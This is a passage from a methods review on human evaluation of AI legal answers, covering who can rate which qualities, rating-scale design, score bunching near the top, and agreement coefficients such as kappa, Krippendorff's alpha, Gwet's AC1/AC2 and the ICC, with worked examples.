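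Lay ratings still help show whether people find an answer persuasive and are likely to rely on it. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, reports a survey experiment with over 900 people, 21% of whom had already used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of that group found the advice credible and acted on it. All the participants then discussed a legal scenario with a chatbot, some after reading a warning like those on real chatbots. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust. In *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who had taken AI legal advice, most did not report checking the advice before acting on it, though some may have done so.

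Researchers can combine lay and expert ratings to estimate harm. Suppose lawyers find that a system gives harmful advice on 10% of questions. If 80% of users would act on that advice, it could harm 8 users in 100, compared with 3 in 100 if only 30% would act. Users' willingness to act has to be measured on the harmful answers, because acting on good advice does no damage. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on general information search, participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when its answer was correct and worse when it was wrong.

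### How a reference answer changes who can rate

People without legal training can rate some forms of correctness if they have a reference answer. Chae and colleagues collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the official answers and the rules they cite. One person asked how to measure a floor that opens onto an outdoor corridor, to find out whether it counts as "windowless" and needs more safety equipment. The official answer cites a fire-safety decree that takes its definition of floor area from a building decree, which measures from the centerlines of walls or columns. A careful reader who has the answer and both decrees can check whether an AI response applies the right definition.

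Two of the paper's authors rated GPT-4o's responses as correct or incorrect in this way. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1. Chae and colleagues explain that the official answers and documents made reliable rating possible without specialized legal expertise.

This method makes rating cheaper, and other people can check the ratings against the same documents. The documents also help raters accept details that are missing from the official answer. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, saw the official answer but not the documents. It rejected 10.8% of the responses even though human raters judged them correct, mostly where the official answer was short and the response was more specific. The lack of documents may explain part of this disagreement.

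The method gives up an independent judgment of the law. A kappa of 0.88 shows that two people applied the official answers in nearly the same way, but they might have agreed just as well if those answers had been as faulty as the ones in LawBench. A fire agency's reading of a rule may also not be the only defensible one, and a rater without legal training will rarely recognize another. This matters less for the fire-safety questions than for many others, because nearly half were about installation and technical standards, and only 15.7% were about how to interpret a regulation or when it applies. The raters had also built the test collection themselves, so outsiders might agree less.

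A good reference does not make every rater competent. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that in the Polish exam case, GPT-4o's marks for style and language were close to the examiners'. But it rated the use of legal provisions and the flow of logic far higher than they did, even though it had the correct analysis. A person might use the same material better, but researchers should test this before relying on it.

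A sensible division of labor is for one specialist to write the reference answer and list known alternatives, and for a second specialist to check both. Students or trained lay raters can then compare the AI responses with the reference answer. If a response reaches a different result or cites a different authority, they should refer it to a specialist instead of marking it wrong.

### Whether senior experts rate better

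There is little direct evidence that a partner with 20 years of experience rates AI legal answers better than a recent graduate, whether "better" means agreeing more closely with other raters or finding more of the real errors.

Escher and colleagues had a law graduate and a student who had finished the first year of law school independently label 102 chatbot responses as either legal advice or only general legal information. With a rubric for each question, their agreement had a kappa of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.90). Two people with different amounts of training can therefore agree fairly well on a narrow question, but these two had written the rubrics together and discussed earlier disagreements. The labels also did not depend on whether the advice was right, and no senior lawyer did the same labeling.

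The fire-safety raters agreed closely without specialized legal expertise, while the correctors in the German exam experiment, who had no point scheme, disagreed widely. The tasks are too different to compare the figures directly, but the results suggest that clear instructions and good materials can matter at least as much for agreement as rank does.

The attorneys' comments on missing questions, which drew on their experience with clients, are the best evidence here on finding errors. Escher and colleagues did not ask students or lawyers from other fields to review the same conversations, so it is unclear whether those groups would have missed these problems. The comments also suggest that experience in the relevant field matters more than general seniority. A partner with 25 years in corporate law may know less about foreclosure than a legal aid lawyer in their third year.

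*Judge AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about studies that compare AI with students or research assistants, because it is unclear how their work compares with that of experienced professionals. JudgmentBench provides more direct evidence on the claim about seniority, since it reports results by attorney experience.

In a fair test, researchers would give junior and senior raters from the same field the same answers, some with planted errors, and the same time and sources. They would then count how many errors each group found and how many sound answers it wrongly marked down. Without such a test, it is reasonable to prefer experienced specialists for judging omissions and defensible alternatives, but there is much less reason to pay them to check section numbers.

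### Which group can rate which dimension

| Dimension | Lawyer in the relevant field and jurisdiction | Law student | Lay person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensible result | Yes, with current sources | With a checked reference answer and a list of alternatives | Only whether it matches a reference answer |
| Right authority | Yes, with time to open each source | Yes, with a legal database and instructions to open each source | Only whether a text they are given supports the answer |
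| Completeness | Yes, including facts the answer should have asked for | With a list of required points | With a list of required points in plain language |
| Logic | Yes | Yes, apart from gaps that depend on unfamiliar law | Contradictions and obvious gaps |
| Clarity to a lay reader | Can only guess | Can only guess | Yes, ideally by answering questions about the advice |
| Willingness to act | Only whether they would pass the advice to a client | Only for themselves | Yes, if they resemble the intended users |
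| Warranted trust | Not from a single answer | Not from a single answer | Not from a single answer |

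## Rating scales and why scores bunch near the top

A rater who knows the law and understands the question still has to turn a judgment into a number. The design of the scale affects how much of that judgment the number reflects.

### Choices in designing a scale

The number of points on a rating scale sets the smallest difference a rater can record, which is a quarter of the full range on a scale from 1 to 5. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, review the research on human raters and find it inconclusive on whether more points give better data. Some studies found that extra points made scores more consistent, while others found that very fine scales made them less consistent.

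In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained raters score answers and summaries from nine language models. Most qualities were scored on a five-point scale, but helpfulness had seven points to allow finer distinctions. The raters agreed no more on helpfulness than on completeness, which had five points (alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 for both). The comparison is loose because the two qualities differ.

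The numbers on a scale also affect how raters interpret it. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone saw the same words at the two ends of a scale, but some people saw it numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to +5. People with the negative numbers chose the lower half less often because they took the bottom to mean the opposite of the quality instead of its absence. In a legal study, raters could likewise take the lowest correctness score to mean either that an answer has nothing useful in it or that it would make the user lose a good claim. Describing each point in words removes this doubt.

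A midpoint is ambiguous too. On a five-point scale, one rater may give a 3 because the answer is half right, another because they can't tell. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so raters must decide whether an answer is more acceptable than not. That suits a question such as whether a lawyer could pass the advice on, but it distorts the score of an answer that is half right.

Raters who can't tell need a "cannot judge" option, and researchers have to decide how to count it. Jo and colleagues use one collection of online comments in which raters could choose "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "hard to say". A comment's score is the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic labels, so "hard to say" counts the same as "not toxic". Researchers can avoid this by excluding "cannot judge" responses. But raters will probably choose that option most often for the hardest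 answers, so excluding them may raise the mean of the rest. A study should therefore report how many responses it excluded for each system.

Raters can score a whole answer or its parts. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split Italian tax judgments into separate legal issues, and two experts with PhDs in tax law scored the free-text fields. Scoring the parts shows where a text fails, but it can miss omissions, because an answer may leave out a time limit even when every sentence in it is right.

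In Error Span Annotation, a method for rating translations, raters mark each error as minor or major, flag missing content, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this score to be more robust than one given without marking errors, because raters can see the errors they marked when they score the passage.

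### What averaging assumes

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal data, which means their order is meaningful but the distances between them are unknown. Averaging the scores treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the two may differ in size.

Suppose system A gets a 4 on each of two answers, while system B gets a 5 and a 2. A has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.5. But suppose a 4 means that a lawyer must check the answer first and a 5 means that the client can act on it. If the step from 4 to 5 is worth five times as much as any other step, a 5 counts as 9, and B has the higher mean from the same ratings, 5.5 against 4.0.

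Some comparisons of mean scores don't depend on the distances between points on the scale. If A's share of scores at or above each point on a five-point scale is at least as large as B's, then A's mean can't be lower than B's under any spacing that the raters share. Readers can check this only if a study publishes how often raters gave each score.

Few researchers treat uneven spacing between scale points as a serious problem. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert scales, the usual name for scales of this type. Every article they found that analyzed ordinal data treated the points as evenly spaced. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a count in which 68 of 85 papers did the same.

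Liddell and Kruschke show that assuming equal gaps between scores can produce false differences, hide real ones and sometimes reverse them. They recommend the ordered-probit model, which assumes that each answer has an unseen quality on a continuous line. Four cut points divide the line into five ranges, one for each score, and the model estimates where the cut points lie instead of assuming that they are evenly spaced.

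Statisticians have argued for decades about how much it matters whether ratings are treated as ordered categories or as ordinary numbers. In practice the two approaches often agree. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), for example, experts rated simulated AI counseling from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and ordinal models gave results in the same direction as the ordinary scores.

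*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that mean scores can rank two systems in the wrong order even when the points on the scale are equally far apart. Suppose raters judge quality on a continuous line from 0 to 5 and round up to a whole number. Every answer from system X has a quality of 4.0 and scores 4. Half of system Y's answers have a quality of 4.1 and score 5, and the other half have a quality of 3.1 and score 4. Y is worse on average (3.6 against 4.0) but gets the higher mean score (4.5 against 4.0). Rounding up adds less than one point to a score, so it can reverse the order only when the systems' average quality differs by less than one point.

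Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested a 5-point scale on stories written by people and by GPT-3 models of different sizes. They expected five preferences, such as one for a larger model over the next smaller one, but the average ratings showed only two of them.

### What a mean of 4.72 implies

Systems often have similar scores near the top of a scale, where there is little room to differ. SyLeR's mean trust score, for example, is 4.72 out of 5. If raters give only whole numbers, at least 72% of the scores must be 5s. Suppose a share *p* of the scores are 5s and the rest are 4s. The mean is then 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + *p*, so a mean of 4.72 requires *p* = 0.72. Any scores below 4 would require even more 5s. If raters may give half points, the minimum falls to 44%.

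Three raters scoring 50 answers produce 150 scores. With a mean of 4.72, these add up to 708 out of a possible 750, so the raters took off 42 points. They may have given 42 scores of 4 and the rest 5s, which would mean that no answer seriously worried anyone. Or they may have given ten 1s, one 3 and the rest 5s, which would mean that a few answers struck them as untrustworthy. The difference would matter to a client. The mean is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.45 in the first and 1.01 in the second.

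A high mean also limits how much improvement a later study can measure. On the same questions with the same raters, a flawless system could beat SyLeR by at most 0.28 points on trust. SyLeR beat Naive SFT by 1.03 points, so the scale has no room for another improvement of that size. Small leads are hard to confirm. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), even when scores vary little, reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a 1-to-5 scale takes ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

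Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that scores bunched near the top when language models judged one another's answers. Most averages were between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0. The judges favored their own answers by only about 0.02, but that was comparable to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Bunched scores also lower chance-corrected measures of agreement such as kappa.

### Two systems with the same mean

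When scores bunch near the top, they can hide a difference that every rater sees. Suppose a 5 means "good: right result and right authority", and two systems each answer 100 questions.

| Quality of the answer | Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error | 4 | 20 answers | 20 answers |
| Right result and authority | 5 | 80 answers | 20 answers |
| Also gives the time limit, the next step and any facts that would change the result | 5 | 0 answers | 60 answers |
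| Mean | | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Mean if the best answers could score 6 | | 4.80 | 5.40 |

B is much more useful, but a rater who follows the labels cannot record that. If B made small errors in five more of its merely good answers, its mean would fall to 4.75 and it would rank below A. On a scale with a sixth point, B would still lead by 5.35 to 4.80 despite those errors.

### Causes of compression and how to tell them apart

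The lack of a rating above "good" is only one reason scores are high. Researchers can separate the main causes by changing one part of the study at a time.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | Add a weaker system, and add harder questions | The weaker system also does well on the old questions, and scores fall on the new ones |
| Strong systems | Add a weaker system on the same questions | Only the weaker system scores low |
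| Vague labels | Have the raters score the same answers again with described points | The scores spread out |
| Lenient raters | Plant serious errors and ask raters to mark every error they find | Raters mark the errors but still give a 4 or 5, even with described points |
| Avoidance of extremes | Include an excellent answer and a worthless one | The excellent answer gets a 4 and the worthless one a 2 |
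| A reference answer that all systems approach | Hide the reference or replace it with a fuller one | The scores spread out although the answers are the same |

A question's difficulty depends on the system answering it, so easy questions and strong systems often go together. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports human ratings of one translation system on two test sets from WMT, a yearly machine-translation competition. For widely used languages, the 2024 set was nearly solved, while the 2026 set was much harder. The system was the same, so its strength can't explain the difference, but the scale's labels and some of the raters had changed, which may have contributed.

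Researchers already commonly plant errors to check whether raters are paying attention. Spiliopoulou and colleagues altered some answers so that they deserved low scores, and removed raters who repeatedly failed to notice. Researchers can also find lenient raters by giving everyone the same answers. Kocmi and colleagues had every rater for a language complete one identical task, which makes it possible to estimate each rater's bias. This method identifies raters who are more lenient than the others, but detecting leniency that all raters share requires answers of known quality.

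The SyLeR table allows a few guesses. Raters who avoid extremes would give many 4s, so that habit can't be the main reason for a trust score in which at least 72% of the ratings were 5s. The correctness scores fit the last cause in the table of causes. Zhang and colleagues trained all four systems on 100 example answers from the same collection that supplied the "true answers", and their definition of correctness rewards closeness to those answers. The four systems' scores were closer together on correctness than on any other quality. The systems may also have been about equally correct, and only a new rating with better references could show which explanation is right.

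### Remedies and their costs

Few studies have directly tested scale formats on legal answers. Most recent evidence comes from translation. Judging a translation is more constrained than judging legal advice because raters can check it against a source text.

Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested two versions of a 0-to-100 scale with professional translators in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). The older version had short labels at four points. The new one had steps of 5 and described five bands by how much work the text still needed. For example, a score of 45 to 60 meant that a translation was usable only after substantial revision. With the new version, the average difference between two raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, but the time per passage rose from 151 to 167 seconds and the ranking of the systems did not become more stable. The new version also had colors and a more detailed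 tutorial, so the descriptions may not be the only reason the raters' scores were closer.

A legal scale could use the same idea. A 5 would mean that a lawyer could send the answer unchanged, and a 4 that it needs an addition. A 3 would mean that the result is right but the lawyer must correct the authority or a step in the reasoning. A 2 would mean that the answer is wrong on a point that affects what the user should do, and a 1 that the user could lose money or a right because of it. Under this scale, most of system A's answers in the example would get a 4.

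Sample answers for the top and bottom scores would further help raters use the scale consistently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that without them, one person may score everything between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100, so their average means little. They add that samples work only if the range of ideal answers is small. A specialist would have to write samples for each legal question, including several top-scoring answers on contested points.

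Harder questions can reduce bunching near the top of the scale. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) show that the best system for each language in the 2024 translation competition almost always scored 90 to 100. When they kept only the quarter of texts that a program trained to predict difficulty rated hardest, the mean score of all systems fell from 84.4 to 79.1, and the share of perfect scores fell from 20.7% to 12.1%. A language model that judged difficulty from the text was much less useful, since the texts it picked had a mean score of 83.0. The 2025 competition used a newer version of the program for three types of text, and even the top systems often scored below 90.

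Using hard questions is probably the best remedy when the systems really are good, but the mean score then doesn't show how a system does on ordinary questions. The program also tended to pick long texts. In law, the hardest questions are often contested, so they need raters who can recognize more than one defensible answer.

Adding points to a rating scale is easy, but it helps only if raters can see a difference and know which score it deserves. The 2024 translation scores bunched between 90 and 100 even though raters could use the whole range from 0 to 100. A new scale also makes results harder to compare with those of older studies. When Jo and colleagues had five language models score texts, changing one feature of the scale moved the scores by about a tenth of the range. About 20% of the texts moved between the low, middle and high categories, and a detailed rubric did not help. Human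 raters may react differently, but it would be unwise to compare means from different scales without a test.

Counting errors shows developers what to fix, but a plain count gives a typo the same weight as a missed deadline. Weighting errors by severity corrects this. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists weighted scores for English-to-German translations from 2020, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). The method distinguished good translations from better ones, with three sets of human translations scoring between 0.75 and 1.41 and the best machine translations scoring 2.02.

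In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), most automatic measures matched experts' weighted-error rankings better than the competition's original human scores did. This is evidence against the original scores, but the experts' rankings came from different raters as well as a different method, so the method alone may not explain the result.

Error counts also have a limit, because nothing can score better than zero errors. In the 2024 data that Proietti and colleagues used, 57.7% of translations with weighted error scores were perfect, as were 39.6% of those in the hardest quarter. Kocmi and colleagues warn that error marking may favor translations that are free of errors but flat. A legal answer can likewise contain no errors but give the user little help.

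The method takes expert time, and someone has to choose the weights. If experts deduct 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, five clumsy sentences count as much as a missed time limit.

Ranking lets raters put answers in order even if all of them deserve a 5. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ranking summaries with scoring them. Ranking was more reliable for coherence, where the scores were fairly well spread. For repetition, most scores were 7, the maximum, because most summaries repeated nothing, and neither method separated the systems well. Ranking can thus reveal differences between answers that would get the same score, but only if those differences exist. It also doesn't show how good the answers are in absolute terms, since the best of four dangerous answers still ranks first.

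Zouhar and colleagues tested a compromise in which raters see several translations together but score each one separately. With three on the screen instead of one, the time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between raters fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100. Raters of legal answers would also save time by reading the question and looking up the law only once, but three long answers are harder to keep in mind than three short passages.

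## Agreement coefficients and when they mislead

To check whether scores are reliable, researchers have two or more raters score the same answers and summarize their agreement as a single number, called an agreement coefficient. Several coefficients exist, and their values for the same ratings can be as far apart as −0.03 and 0.94.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of answers that two raters score the same. With three or more raters, it is usually the share of all rater pairs that agree. Some researchers also report agreement within one point, which counts a 4 and a 5 as a match.

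Raw agreement can be high even when raters mark none of the same words. Artstein describes a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which concern the renaming of genes. If two raters each marked 200 with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text, because both left almost all of it unmarked.

Cohen's kappa therefore compares raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

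kappa = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*P* is raw agreement. *E* is the agreement the raters would reach if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Suppose one rater calls 80% of the answers good and the other calls 70% good. If they scored at random, both would say "good" for 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the answers and "bad" for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so *E* is 0.62. If they actually agree on 81%, kappa is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.50, which means they reached half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as random scoring, and a negative value means less.

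*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that *E* comes from a model of how raters would assign scores if they did not really agree, rather than from direct observation, and that different coefficients use different models. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses each rater's own score frequencies, while Fleiss' kappa, for three or more, pools the frequencies across raters.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

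Plain kappa counts a 5 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 5 and a 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common quadratic weights, the credit for scores *i* and *j* on a scale from 1 to 5 is

credit = 1 − (*i* − *j*)² / 16

Two raters who are one point apart get a credit of 0.94, two points apart 0.75, three points apart 0.44, and four points apart 0. The formula for kappa stays the same, but *P* is now the average credit the raters got and *E* is the average credit they would get at random.

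Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

For numerical scores, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave the same answer. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between scores drawn at random from all the ratings. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores, so it suits studies in which each lawyer rates only some of the answers. Researchers can use it for unordered categories or ranks by changing how they measure the difference. In Krippendorff's example with four raters, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as unordered categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as evenly spaced numbers.

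### Gwet's AC1 and AC2

Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* because kappa can be very low when almost all the ratings fall in one category. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different *E*.

Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the right category or guesses. Agreement by chance can then occur only when at least one rater guesses, and with two categories a guess leads to agreement half the time. Since nobody knows how often raters guess, Gwet estimates this from how evenly the ratings are spread. If *p* is the share of "good" ratings, the estimate is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when half the ratings are "good" and close to 0 when nearly all are. Half of that is the chance term:

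*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With more than two categories, *E* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

AC2 is the version for ordered scores. *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on labeling types of personal data, uses it with quadratic weights, which give near misses the same partial credit as in weighted kappa. With these weights on a five-point scale, *E* is 0.9375 times the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the five scores.

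### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as ordinary numbers. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + remaining variance)

The remaining variance comes from disagreement among the raters. If this variance is 0.2 and differences in answer quality add 0.8, the ICC is 0.80. If the same raters judge answers of nearly equal quality, with a variance of only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.20, although the raters are just as precise. An ICC therefore describes particular raters judging a particular set of answers. The same is true of alpha, which for squared differences is almost the same calculation as the simplest ICC.

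The ICC has several versions. A consistency ICC ignores constant differences between raters, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts them. If one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3 and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.67. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, along with the simplest version, because a gap between them shows that some raters score more harshly than others.

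| Coefficient | Scores it suits | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Any set of categories or scores | Two or more |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, such as right, wrong and unclear | Two |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scores, such as 1 to 5 | Two |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered categories | Usually three or more |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, even if some are missing | Two or more |
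| AC1 | Unordered categories | Two or more |
| AC2 | Ordered or numerical scores | Two or more |
| ICC | Numbers with evenly spaced points | Two or more |

### The kappa paradox

Suppose two raters judge 100 legal answers as good or bad. Both call 94 good. They disagree on the other six, with each rater calling a different three bad. Raw agreement is 0.94.

Each rater called 97% of the answers good, so *E* for kappa is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03, slightly worse than random scoring. For AC1, *E* is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.94.

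Now suppose the raters agree that 47 answers are good and 47 are bad, and split on six as before. Each rater called half of the answers good, so *E* is 0.5 for both coefficients, and each coefficient is (0.94 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.88.

| Ratings | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 good to both, 6 split | 0.94 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 47 good to both, 47 bad to both, 6 split | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

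Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Kappa drops sharply when nearly all the ratings are alike, even if the number of disagreements stays the same. Gwet gives a similar example in which two raters classify 125 people and agree on 94.4% of them, but get a chance-corrected score of −0.03. He argues that such raters should have a high reliability and that the correction for chance agreement is what makes the score so low.

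But in the second row, the raters found the same 47 bad answers, while in the first, each rater found three, with no overlap between raters. Someone who wanted to know which answers were dangerous would then get a different list from each rater. In the next table, each rater still calls three answers bad, but some of them are the same.

| Bad answers that both raters found | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
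|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.94 | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kappa is useful because it closely follows the share of bad answers that both raters found. But there are so few bad answers that a single answer changes kappa by about a third of a point, which makes the estimate very uncertain. AC1 is much steadier, but here it nearly equals raw agreement and so adds hardly any information.

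### A study of human rights judgments

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had this problem with real legal ratings. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess whether the state had violated that right. They used three prompts: one with little guidance, one with an expert's description of the court's reasoning, and one based on the court's official guide.

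Three senior law students rated the model's assessments under an expert's supervision. They saw the facts, the court's assessment and two of the model's assessments side by side. For each of the four steps in the court's test, such as whether the interference with free expression was lawful, they marked whether the step was present and scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5, or 0 if it was missing. They also scored how concise the whole assessment was. They rated 60 assessments, with 240 steps in total.

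| Rating | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Step present or missing | 97% exact | Fleiss' kappa 0.14 |
| Comprehensiveness | 87% within one point | Alpha 0.09 |
| Conciseness | 91% within one point | Alpha 0.11 |

Raina and colleagues attribute the low coefficients to a known artifact. Almost every step was present and most scores were high, so random scoring would already produce a lot of agreement. They conclude that the students agreed strongly in their judgments, even if the exact scores depended somewhat on the rater.

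The students were unanimous on 95% of the 240 steps and disagreed on 11. The 97% figure is the share of pairs of students who agreed. The published averages for the three prompts imply that 13 of the students' 720 votes were for "missing". Nine steps got one such vote, two got two, and none got all three. When one student marked a step as missing, another given student agreed only about 15% of the time. The kappa of 0.14 reflects this low agreement on which steps were missing, even though the students agreed that GPT-5.4 rarely skipped one.

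Bunching is a weaker explanation for the low alpha on conciseness, because those scores were more spread out. With the guide-based prompt, for example, they had a mean of 4.10 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which would fit a mix of 20% 3s, 50% 4s and 30% 5s. Two students assigning scores at random in those proportions would be within one point of each other 88% of the time, so the observed 91% across all the prompts is weak evidence of agreement. The low alpha probably means that the students seldom agreed on which assessments were more concise.

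The ranking of the prompts gives Raina and colleagues a better argument. All three students put the expert's description first, the official guide second and the prompt with little guidance last. Three people ranking three prompts at random would all choose the same order one time in 36. Raters can disagree about most individual answers and still detect a difference between systems, because many of their errors cancel out in the averages.

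### A study of Italian tax judgments

Piccioli and colleagues chose AC2 for their study of legal issues in tax judgments. Two experts wrote guidelines together and practiced on other judgments. They then each independently gave nine scores from 1 to 5 to each of the 28 issues that the language model DeepSeek V3 had correctly identified in 20 judgments. The experts' means were between 4.32 and 5.00, and AC2 was never below 0.93.

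Piccioli and colleagues conclude that the experts agreed about the model's text. The researchers did not rely on kappa because it is unstable when most items get the same rating, but they reported it in an appendix. The table shows four of the nine scores.

| Quality | Exact agreement | Within one point | AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 92.9% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
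| Legal language of the issue | 89.3% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 100% | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Outcome of the issue | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | Undefined |

AC2 is almost the same for legal language and the form of the summary, but the underlying ratings are very different. For legal language, the means and agreement rates imply that whenever the more lenient expert marked an issue down, the other did too. For the form of the summary, one expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, never to the same summary, and all their other ratings were 5s. AC2 would also have been about 0.98 if they had assigned their 4s at random.

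The two coefficients also rank the qualities differently. Generality has the lowest AC2 of the nine but the second-highest weighted kappa. The experts often gave different scores for it, partly because one was more severe, but they agreed to some extent on which issues were better. Both experts gave every outcome a 5. This is consistent with the model getting every outcome right, but it doesn't show whether the experts would have noticed a wrong one.

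Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) report a milder case in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. At least two of the paper's authors gave a score from 0 to 2 to each of 300 AI explanations of why a statute did or did not apply. Exact agreement was 83.7% and kappa was 0.31. Pawar and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the many scores of 2. These figures imply an *E* of about 0.76, so the raters agreed more than random scoring would predict, but by less than a third of the maximum possible improvement.

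### Whether to believe a low kappa or a high AC2

Careful, skilled raters can still get a low kappa. If nearly all the answers are good, they have few chances to agree on a bad one, and a few slips can bring kappa down to zero. Kappa also varies a lot from sample to sample in this situation. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations of yes-or-no ratings in which AC1 often varied less than several forms of kappa. The researchers who ran them recommend AC1 for small, skewed samples. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on recommending legal documents, makes a similar case for AC2, arguing that kappa and alpha can be deceptively low when, for example, 90% of the ratings are the same.

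A high AC2, however, can come from raters who can't tell the answers apart. Suppose all scores are 4 or 5, and two raters each toss a coin to choose between them. They will give the same score half the time and be one point apart the other half, which earns a credit of 0.9375. *P* is therefore 0.969 and *E* is 0.469, so AC2 is 0.94. Even if the two raters gave opposite scores to every answer, with half 4s and half 5s each, AC2 would be 0.88. Weighted kappa would be 0 for the coin tosses and −1 for the opposite scores.

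Agreement within one point is even less informative here. When all scores are 4 or 5, no two scores can differ by more than one point, so this agreement is always 100%. It is more informative when raters use the full scale from 1 to 5, but even two people who choose scores uniformly at random are within one point of each other 52% of the time.

The SyLeR study reported no agreement coefficient. If its trust scores, which averaged 4.72, were all 4s and 5s, raters who assigned them at random would get an AC2 of about 0.96. A coefficient that high would have looked reassuring without showing that the raters could recognize a more trustworthy answer.

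The dispute partly depends on why the scores are skewed. Gwet's chance term is small for skewed ratings because he takes skew as a sign that raters knew what they were doing. That is reasonable if most answers are good and the raters checked them, but wrong if the raters gave 5s out of habit or leniency. Researchers can't tell which happened from the coefficients, but they can plant errors in some answers and see whether raters catch them. The choice of coefficient also matters less when the sample includes both good and bad answers, as shown by the balanced example, where kappa and AC1 are both 0.88.

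AC1 and kappa also measure different things, so researchers shouldn't replace one with the other just because it is higher. Many researchers describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch, who called 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these limits were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the labels for AC1, and if they were applied to AC2, the agreement between the coin tosses would count as "almost perfect".

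### From one rater to a panel

Most studies average the scores of several raters, and an average is more reliable than a single score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If *r* is single-rater reliability and *k* is the number of raters, then

panel reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The formula follows from the definition of the ICC. If the total variance of one rater's scores is 1, differences between answers account for *r* of it and the rater's errors for 1 − *r*. Averaging the scores of *k* raters leaves the variance between answers unchanged but divides the error variance by *k*, as long as the raters' errors are independent. The panel's reliability is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*), which simplifies to the formula above.

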